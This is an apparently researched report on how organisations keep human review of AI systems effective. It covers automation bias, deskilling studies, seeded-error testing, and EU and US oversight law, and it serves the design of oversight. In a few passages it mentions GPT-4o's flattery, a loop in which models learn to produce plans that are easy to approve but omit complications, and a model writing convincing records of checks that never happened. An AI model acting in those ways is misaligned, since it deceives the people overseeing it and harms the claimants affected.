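| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit | Only people |
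| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit |

Comparing a claimant's income with the limit needs little discretion, so the agency could automate it once tests show that the assistant does it reliably. Deciding whether she had a good reason for applying late needs much more discretion, and by default a caseworker should do it.

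Green wrote before language models were in wide use, and they weaken his premise that algorithms follow predetermined rules and can't adapt to unusual circumstances. A language model can read a claimant's account of a family emergency and respond to its details, so it is no longer obvious that machines can't exercise discretion. The experiments Green calls for would have to test whether a model does so well or consistently. His evidence on reviewers is also more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved on the machine when they were already better at the task.

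Others try to improve the conditions under which people review. Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine, rather than just add a person to it. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships between the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. Caseworkers who used to ask a colleague about a difficult claim may stop asking when the assistant sounds certain. If Banks is right, managers can raise a reviewer's detection rate by changing how the office works.

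Institutional scrutiny can stop an agency from adopting a bad system, but it doesn't help the one claimant in 1,000 whom an approved system wrongly refuses. Approval also goes out of date quickly if the agency updates its assistant every month, and a council that has to approve dozens of systems could start approving them without checking them carefully, as tired reviewers do.

### Writing down what an answer must contain

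Dietz proposes involving people earlier, before the automated judge has given any verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a short statement of the same argument from the University of New Hampshire, cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues that found automation bias when people saw the system's assessment first. If developers then use corrections affected by that bias to improve the automated judge, they train it partly on its own mistakes.

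The alternative uses *nuggets*, which are single pieces of information that an answer should contain or avoid. Researchers who evaluate search systems have used nuggets for two decades, but the method was expensive because people had to compare every nugget with every answer. A language model can now make these comparisons.

Suppose a claimant asks whether she can get housing support while working part-time. In Dietz's prototype, a caseworker would proceed as follows:

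1. She reads several systems' answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote which. When she notices something important, she highlights it or writes a note in her own words.
2. She puts each item into a category. The current income limit might be a "must have", the usual waiting time a "should have", and a promise that the claim will succeed an "avoid".
3. A model rewrites her note as a clear, self-contained question, which she can edit. It may not add criteria of its own.
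4. Before she commits to the wording, the software shows her which answers would match it. If the wording is too narrow it will match nothing, and if it is too broad it will match almost everything.
5. The model compares all the answers with all the nuggets, and records a grade and a supporting quotation for each match. The software combines the grades into a score, and the caseworker checks whether the resulting ranking of systems makes sense.

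A manager who doubts a score can trace it to a particular nugget, the caseworker who wrote it and the sentence in the answer that matched. This is harder when a judge gives only an overall score, such as seven out of ten. The caseworker also never has to accept or reject a machine's verdict on an answer's quality before forming her own view.

Dietz describes a prototype and reports no measurements of how well it works, so the case for it rests on evidence about the alternatives. The model can still make matching mistakes. Nuggets are specific to particular questions, so the agency could write them for its 100 most common questions but not for everything claimants might ask. The model also checks only for what people have written down, so a list of required facts would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery.

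### When people change their criteria

Asking people to write the criteria assumes that they know what they want. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often work this out only while reading outputs. They gave nine experienced developers a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria, has the user mark some outputs good or bad, and selects automated checks that agree with those marks. The developers used it to check a model that extracted the names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets.

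Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistake they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Another could not decide whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need to grade some outputs before they can work out the criteria for grading.

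The researchers doubt that more time would solve the problem, because people's criteria depended on which outputs they happened to see. They compare setting criteria to the law, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier ones did not settle. Their study was small, and the developers were working on a task they had just been given. Caseworkers who apply written benefits rules would start with firmer criteria, at least for facts such as the income limit. They would probably change their minds more about whether an answer is clear or kind.

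Adding a criterion affects oversight differently from relaxing one. If a caseworker notices that answers never mention the deadline for appeals and starts checking for it, the evaluation improves. But if a caseworker stops objecting to vague answers because all the answers are vague, the model's usual output becomes the standard for judging it. A manager who saw only the scores could not tell whether the assistant had improved or the caseworkers had come to expect less.

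Teams could reasonably review their evaluation criteria on a schedule and keep them fixed in between. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The team discussed changes to its criteria in two regular weekly meetings with the project's main stakeholder. This shows that a small team can keep such a schedule, but not that the schedule produces better criteria. Experts on the project also complained of fatigue from repetitive tasks, which is a reason to meet less often once the criteria stabilize.

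Every revision of the criteria makes new scores hard to compare with old ones unless someone grades the old answers again, as Shankar and colleagues suggest. Nuggets make this much less work. If the agency adds the appeals deadline to its list of nuggets in June, the model can search January's answers for it overnight, whereas people who had given each answer an overall score would have to read them all again. Dietz also has people read real outputs before they write any nuggets, and so accepts much of the objection. To guard against falling standards, the agency could require staff to give a written reason whenever they relax a criterion, and ask a caseworker who has not seen recent answers to review the change.

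### Where the proposals conflict

An agency could follow several of these proposals at once because they concern different choices. It could publish its case for using the assistant, have caseworkers write the test criteria, and send proposed refusals to a person. Green would allow human review wherever there is good evidence that it works.

When that evidence is missing, a law that simply requires a human decision rests on the assumption that the human will help, while Green assumes the opposite until the agency has shown otherwise. The agency could find out whether its own caseworkers help by placing known errors among real claims and counting how many they catch. In the earlier example, they would have to catch more than 20% to justify the cost of checking every claim.

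It is harder to know whether people can say in advance what makes a decision right. If they can, caseworkers could write the criteria once and leave most claims to the assistant. But someone has to keep reading individual cases if a fair decision depends on details that nobody recognises as important until they appear. The answer probably differs within a single claim, since caseworkers can easily write down the income limit but not what counts as a good reason for applying late.

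Experiments cannot settle whether a machine's correct decision can still wrong the person it affects. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 1% of eligible claimants and caseworkers working alone wrongly refuse 3%. Among 10,000 eligible claimants, requiring a human decision would result in 200 more wrongful refusals. Anyone who cares only about accuracy would choose the assistant, while a supporter of the right to a human decision has to argue that the right justifies those extra refusals.

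The agency can avoid much of this conflict by limiting what the caseworker may change. The assistant could approve claims by itself, while a caseworker hears everyone it proposes to refuse and can only overturn refusals. The hearings then cannot add to the 100 wrongful refusals and may reduce them. This arrangement would take caseworkers' time and lead to some payments to people who don't qualify. People who insist that a human decide would still object that each hearing starts from the machine's refusal, and the evidence on automation bias gives them good reason to worry.

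## How can an organisation keep its reviewers attentive and competent?

Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers hear only the claimants whom the assistant proposes to refuse. They then have to recognise wrong refusals even though they don't decide ordinary claims themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same difficulty in industrial plants, where computers normally ran the process and people took over when something went wrong. Designers who considered operators unreliable automated the tasks they could and left the rest to the operators.

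### Why automation leaves people less prepared

People keep the knowledge they need to take over only by using it. Bainbridge argues that people recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator who has only watched a screen for two years may have become a beginner again, yet an emergency demands more skill than a normal day. The first people to monitor automated plants had usually run plants by hand, and Bainbridge saw that later generations would lack those skills. The agency's current caseworkers decided thousands of claims before they had the assistant, but the people it hires next year will not have done so.

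Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour before their attention lapses. Managers can make operators log the readings to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

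This argument comes from industrial experience, and only part of it applies to caseworkers. Reading a claimant's file keeps a person busier than watching a dial, but the knowledge needed to do it still fades without use.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, claim that overseeing an AI agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to follow a fast stream of plans, actions and explanations while trying to get work done. They cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Delegating more work to the agent also gives them less practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

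One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that the person has to keep in mind. This is a good reason to think that agents are harder to oversee, but it does not show that people get worse at overseeing them. Much of their evidence also concerns people who use AI to do a task, rather than people who only check its work.

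### Evidence that skills decline

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. They counted only procedures the doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

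This study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not tell whether the doctors had lost skill or were working faster because they were busier.

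Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: without AI, with it, and without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and their rate in the last phase was 36.3%. However, some of them performed few procedures in that phase, and after adjustment for differences between the doctors, the rate was about the same as in the first. The trial was not randomised, and the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%.

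Both results may be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using AI. An organisation that uses its assistant every day is in the same position as the Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish finding as a signal from a study whose design was open to confounding, which seems fair.

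Randomised experiments give firmer evidence, though mostly about people who are still learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 participants in total. In the second, which corrected a flaw in the first, people worked on 11 fraction problems with or without a chatbot that had the answers, then on three more alone. Those who had lost the chatbot solved 71% of the last three, while those who never had it solved 77%. In a similar test of reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%. In two of the three experiments, people who had lost the chatbot also skipped significantly more problems.

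How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second fraction experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues also tested everyone immediately after a session of 10 to 15 minutes, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts or builds up.

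*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) examined skills closer to a reviewer's. In the trial, 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. According to Anthropic, which published the trial, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether a person can tell that code is wrong and why. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern in logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available.

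*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies of learning mostly cover students and novices, not skilled workers. There is therefore stronger evidence that new caseworkers may never learn to judge a claim than that experienced ones will lose that skill.

Managers may not notice when reviewers lose skill, because their AI-assisted work can look just as good. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, makes this point about 10,419 competitive programmers. Some use AI to support their practice and others use it to avoid practising, yet both can submit the same solution. Yao's observational data suggest that contests that ban AI admit the first group and screen out the second.

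### When careless approvals become training data

Poor review could also make the AI system itself worse. Developers train models partly on human feedback, and they often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users object. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop that could follow:

1. A tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed plan without examining it.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the model on it.
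3. The model learns to produce more plans of that kind, which may leave out complications.
4. Reviewers find these plans easier to approve and examine them even less.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer rewards a model for getting approval but wants correct actions that somebody has checked. For example, a developer who used the testers' decisions in Anthropic's experiment as training labels would mark 86% of the dangerous commands as acceptable.

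Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and cite no case in which all of it has been observed. The flattering version of GPT-4o is evidence for one part, since OpenAI believes that training on users' ratings contributed to the fault. But those users seem to have rated the answers well because they liked them, not because they were too tired to read them. To demonstrate the whole loop, researchers would need to know how carefully people had reviewed the outputs used in training, and whether later versions of the model then received less scrutiny.

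In the meantime, if the benefits agency uses caseworkers' approvals to adjust its assistant or validate its judge, it can take the simple precaution of leaving out approvals from periods when those caseworkers were missing known errors.

### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known mistake placed among real cases to measure whether reviewers notice it. In airport security, a well-known precedent, software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and reveals that it was artificial after the screener has decided.

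At the agency, a senior caseworker could copy a correct decision, change one fact and put the copy in the review queue. The software would have to keep the altered copy from reaching a claimant, whatever the reviewer did. It would then tell the reviewer that the copy had been planted as a test.

Suppose caseworkers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors in a month. Their detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. In the same month, they find 24 real errors. If they catch real errors as often as seeded ones, the number that occurred is about:

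24 / 0.80 = 30

So they missed about six. The ends of the interval give totals of 27 and 36, and the range is a little wider still because the number of real errors they caught also depends partly on chance.

This estimate is too low if the seeds are easier to spot than real errors. Suppose 38 of the 50 seeds were obvious, such as a wrong form number, and caseworkers caught 36 of them. The other 12 were subtle, such as a rule applied to the wrong kind of tenancy, and they caught only 4. If three quarters of real errors are subtle, the detection rate for real errors is:

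0.25 × 36/38 + 0.75 × 4/12 ≈ 0.49

The same 24 discoveries then suggest that about 49 errors occurred and that caseworkers missed 25 of them.

The agency should therefore report the detection rate separately for each type of error. It should copy its seeded errors from real mistakes, including those discovered only on appeal, although this still leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. It also needs more than a dozen seeded errors of each type, because catching 4 of 12 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 14% to 61%.

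Seeding can change how people review. Suppose a caseworker checks 50 claims a day and one in 1,000 contains an error, so she sees a real error about once every 20 working days. If the agency adds one artificial error a week, four out of five errors she sees will be artificial. She may become more alert because errors are no longer so rare, in which case her measured detection rate will apply only while the seeding continues. Testing her 50 times would also take nearly a year, so the agency would do better to measure whole teams.

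Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A reviewer who approves everything may benefit from trusting the assistant less, but too little trust would cause false alarms. Telling reviewers which errors were planted helps them judge the assistant more fairly. The agency should also plant some correct decisions that look odd, since a caseworker who objected to everything would catch every planted error.

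Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, a change of task or more training when they miss seeds. They also warn that an employer could use this kind of monitoring to evaluate performance. If caseworkers expected a missed seed to count against them, they would have good reason to warn each other about that week's seeds.

### Blind double review

Seeded errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. Blind double review instead has two people judge the same real case without seeing each other's verdict, and a third person settles any disagreement. If the second reviewer could see the first verdict, they might go along with it. The overlap between the errors the two reviewers find gives an estimate of how many both missed, by the same calculation as for two separate audits. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers learned the same wrong rule.

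In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse.

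Having a second person read every case may therefore not be worth the effort where a good automated system exists. But MASAI had no group with a single unaided reader, so it does not show how much the second reader adds. The agency could have a second caseworker review one in 20 cases, chosen at random, which would add about 5% to the reviewing work and show how often caseworkers disagree.

### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

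Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. In the heart-sound trial, recording a first judgement did not help physicians catch the AI's errors, but it let the researchers see that physicians were giving up correct answers.

The agency could use first judgements in the same way. A caseworker who often changes a correct decision after seeing the assistant's answer needs more confidence in her own judgement, while one whose first decisions are often wrong needs training in the rules. Attempting the claim first may also preserve skill, and *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* suggests designing interfaces to encourage this. A first attempt takes as long as deciding the claim without the assistant, so the agency could ask for one only on a sample of claims.

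### Workload limits and rotation

Approval fatigue is a reason to limit how many cases a person reviews in a session. Bainbridge's half-hour figure comes from people watching for rare signals, so it is a poor guide to how long someone can read claims. The agency could find its own limit by recording where in a session each seeded error appeared and whether the caseworker caught it. If caseworkers caught 80% of the seeded errors in their first 40 cases and 50% of those in later cases, 40 would be a sensible limit.

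A daily limit on how many conversations each caseworker checks helps only if the agency also decides what happens to the rest. When its automated reviewer flagged 6,300 conversations a day, each of its 40 caseworkers had about 158 to check. With a limit of 80 each, 3,100 conversations a day would have been left over. The agency would then have had to hire more people, hold back the model's answers in those conversations or admit that nobody would check them.

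Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work, though their inventory gives no figures for how much each would help. Rotation can also add handover time. Bainbridge notes that operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A person who takes over an agent halfway through a long task may need a similar overlap with the previous supervisor.

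### Regular unaided practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. The agency could give each caseworker a few ordinary claims a week to decide without the assistant.

If the AI did cause the decline in Poland, practice alone may not be enough. After the doctors began using the AI, they still performed 648 of their 1,382 procedures without it, but their detection rate in those procedures fell. One possible reason is that a doctor who misses a growth usually gets no feedback. Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback. After deciding a practice claim, a caseworker should therefore see how an experienced colleague decided it and why.

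New caseworkers probably need this practice most. They could decide claims without the assistant for their first few months and pass a test without it before they start reviewing its decisions. Bainbridge adds that nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, and that it is ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Some practice claims should therefore be ones the written rules do not settle.

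### A protected budget for reading

Caseworkers can read a random sample of the conversations that the automated reviewer did not flag to learn what it misses. Because this reading has no deadline, a manager with a backlog will be tempted to cancel it. The agency can protect it by reserving fixed hours that nobody may use to clear the backlog.

If each of the 40 caseworkers spends two hours a week reading unflagged conversations, together they can read 1,600. When the automated reviewer missed 600 of the 2,000 faulty conversations a day, about 0.64% of the unflagged ones were faulty, so a week's reading would include about ten faulty conversations. That is a small fraction of the thousands missed each week, but enough to reveal a common type of mistake. The reading also keeps caseworkers familiar with ordinary conversations.

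Reading can become mechanical, so the agency could ask each reader to bring one question to a weekly meeting, such as why the assistant rarely mentions appeals. Staff could then turn the best questions into instructions for an auditing agent.

### Authority to stop the system

Reviewers also need permission to act on what they find. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant is using last year's income limit. If she is right, 500 claimants a day are getting wrong answers. Suspending the assistant's answers on that subject would make 2,000 people wait a day for a caseworker.

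On average, each day of suspension prevents 100 wrong answers (20% of 500). This could well justify the delay if wrong answers would lead some claimants to give up on money they are owed. But four times out of five, the caseworker will have stopped the system when it had no fault. If her manager judges her by whether the fault turned out to be real, she will soon learn not to raise concerns. The manager should instead ask whether she had good reason for concern at the time.

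Mitchell and colleagues therefore want organisations to reward careful oversight and remove productivity targets that discourage it. They would also keep the job away from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. At the agency, a manager whose bonus depends on clearing claims quickly should not decide whether to restart the assistant.

If the agency cannot manage without the assistant, the authority to suspend it is also useless. Forty caseworkers could not come close to answering 100,000 conversations a day. The agency needs a way to suspend the assistant on one subject at a time and a plan for the claimants affected. Staff should rehearse both in advance.

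People may also use a stop button when they don't suspect a fault. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Recording the reason for each stop would help the agency tell whether someone suspected a fault or disliked the system.

### Measuring the quality of review

Managers usually have two figures to hand: how many reviews staff have signed off, and how often reviewers override the machine. A completed sign-off shows only that somebody pressed a button. The override rate is more informative, but it mixes together three things:

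override rate = (error rate × detection rate) + (share of correct outputs × false alarm rate)

Two very different teams can therefore have the same override rate:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that contain an error | 3% | 10% |
| Errors the team overrides | 90% | 20% |
| Correct outputs the team overrides | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| **Override rate** | **3.0%** | **3.0%** |
| Errors missed per 1,000 outputs | 3 | 80 |

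A falling override rate may mean that the assistant has improved or that the reviewers have stopped looking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for patterns within the figures. Attention may be slipping if reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, if reviewers disagree less towards the end of a session, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

They acknowledge that these measures amount to workplace surveillance and lose their value once they become targets. A caseworker who must spend three minutes on each case can leave it open without reading it, and one who must override 3% of decisions can choose them at random. Seeded errors are harder to game, provided the agency also counts false alarms, because it already knows the right answers.

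The agency could publish a short monthly summary for each team, with detection rates by type of seeded error, false alarms, disagreements in double review, and the share of corrections that reached claimants in time. For a sample of individual cases, it could keep a fuller record containing:

- what the reviewer saw, including the version of the assistant and the documents available;
- her own verdict, if she gave one before seeing the assistant's;
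- which facts she checked, and against which source;
- what she decided and why;
- what changed for the claimant, and when.

An entry that reads only "Reviewed and approved" would not meet this standard. A caseworker could instead write that they compared the March payslip with that month's income limit, found that the assistant had counted a one-off bonus as regular pay, and reversed the refusal before the letter went out. A language model could write an equally convincing entry about a check that never happened, so a colleague should reopen a few of these cases each month and look at the payslip.

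## What do laws and outside auditors require, and can they detect a formality?

A regulator or a court usually starts with the records, whereas a colleague can reopen a caseworker's files and look at the payslip. European law mainly concerns output review by the people who use an AI system. The newer American arrangements have outsiders examine the companies that develop the most powerful models, which is closer to system evaluation.

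### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If the benefits agency buys its assistant from a software company, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

Under Article 14, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

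- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces this duty from the July 2026 version of the Act. The May 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Deployers who have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

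These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer, but neither article mentions incentives. An agency could train its caseworkers, give them a working override and still reward them for speed, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did.

The Act prescribes a particular method of review only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate.

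### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of products covered by Annex I of the Act, and systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring and public services. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

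Many everyday assistants therefore fall outside the oversight duties. The classification depends on what an organisation uses a system for, not on whether it is called a chatbot. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. By this reasoning, the benefits assistant is probably not high-risk while it only explains the rules, but becomes so once it decides housing support claims. A claimant who gives up after a wrong answer loses the same money as one whom the assistant wrongly refuses, but Article 14 would apply only in the second case.

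Article 6(3) also exempts some systems used for Annex III purposes if they pose no significant risk of harm and meet one of several conditions. One such condition is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider decides before launch whether its own system qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them, so a provider can use the presence of a human to avoid the rules on whether that human's oversight is effective. They suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

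None of these duties applies yet in December 2026, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted that year, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

### When a human's decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data when they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, the person has consented, or EU or national law authorises them with adequate safeguards.

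A deployer might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay, and lenders use them to decide on loans. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this can be true even when someone at the lender has real power to decide otherwise.

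They conclude that a deployer could satisfy the AI Act's oversight articles and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. If the benefits agency's caseworkers nearly always adopt the assistant's proposed refusals, a court might treat the proposal as the decision. The agency would then need a law that authorises automated refusals and protects claimants.

The judgment is based on a system's influence on decisions, which is a closer test of meaningful oversight than a person's signature. It does not specify how much influence is too much, and a high rate of agreement does not settle the question. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight by whether it improves decisions. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to err on the side of caution by presuming that the system is operating autonomously and adding effective oversight.

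### Awareness without a standard of detection

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize Article 14 for requiring awareness of automation bias without requiring anyone to reduce it. A provider might comply by displaying a notice that people tend to trust computers too much. The Act sets no maximum miss rate for reviewers and requires no test of whether the notice has helped.

The duty also falls on only one of the two organisations that matter, the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. The deployer controls the workload, the training and the time allowed for each case, all of which affect automation bias, yet Article 26 does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should interpret the deployer's duty to provide competent and supported overseers as covering it.

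Proving a breach would be difficult. One wrong approval does not show that a caseworker deferred to the assistant, since she might have made the same mistake alone. Showing bias requires evidence from many decisions, or an experiment that recreates the working conditions, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be too slow and costly for most cases. They think courts will rely on psychologists to review the conditions of oversight, including time stamps that might reveal inattention.

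Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. In an example from earlier research, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80%. An overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. If the overseer lets the result stand, an outsider cannot easily tell whether she exercised judgement or just accepted the system's output.

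The first of several replies is that the law's text requires that people can oversee a system *effectively*. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this makes effectiveness the legal standard, so a provider that never checks whether its warnings work has not complied. This reading is sensible, but a provider facing a large fine would no doubt contest it.

Another reply is that the science is too unsettled for a fixed standard. Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias and how it interacts with the opposite tendency, distrusting algorithms even when they are better than people. A rule aimed only at over-reliance could also encourage providers to make overseers overrule correct outputs, harming the deployer and the people affected. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, which would let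 the requirements change with the evidence.

Neither difficulty prevents a regulator from requiring measurement. Without setting a minimum, the law could require the deployer to measure how many errors a radiologist or a caseworker catches, report false alarms as well as misses, and explain why the result is good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Checklists are the likely default because they are cheap, and an inspector can complete one without meeting an overseer.

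Regulators have begun to offer guidance on human oversight, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. McClune (2026) is therefore a little unfair to complain, in the November opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody specifies how to carry out human oversight or enforce it. But an inspector cannot tell from a guideline on how to organise oversight whether a particular team catches anything.

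### Outside auditors for developers

American states have started by regulating the developers of models rather than the organizations that use them. Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require independent audits of developers. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a very high threshold of computing power. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, so it does not cover the benefits agency's errors.

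The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company to publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. From 1 January 2028, each company must also hire an auditor every year. The company chooses the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.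 The state also receives the redacted copy.

A bad audit does not by itself stop a company from releasing a model. The Illinois attorney general can sue for violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue, so it may worry more about the published report than the fine.

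The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audits as a possible next phase of AI regulation, in which companies must have their claims verified as well as disclose them. This is a real improvement on self-reporting, but the auditor checks the company against a framework that the company wrote. If the company committed to having experts review a model before release, the auditor can ask whether they did, but a company that committed only to having a manager sign a form complies once the form is signed.

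The trade group TechNet objected that private auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms can do the work. Both may be right, because a firm can be able to audit internal controls and still have no agreed way to measure whether a company's evaluators notice dangerous behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, considers the audit requirement more open to a federal challenge than the similar laws in California and New York, which do not require audits.

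California has focused on who may act as an auditor. SB 813, enacted on 9 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess AI systems. The requirements for these organisations include expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

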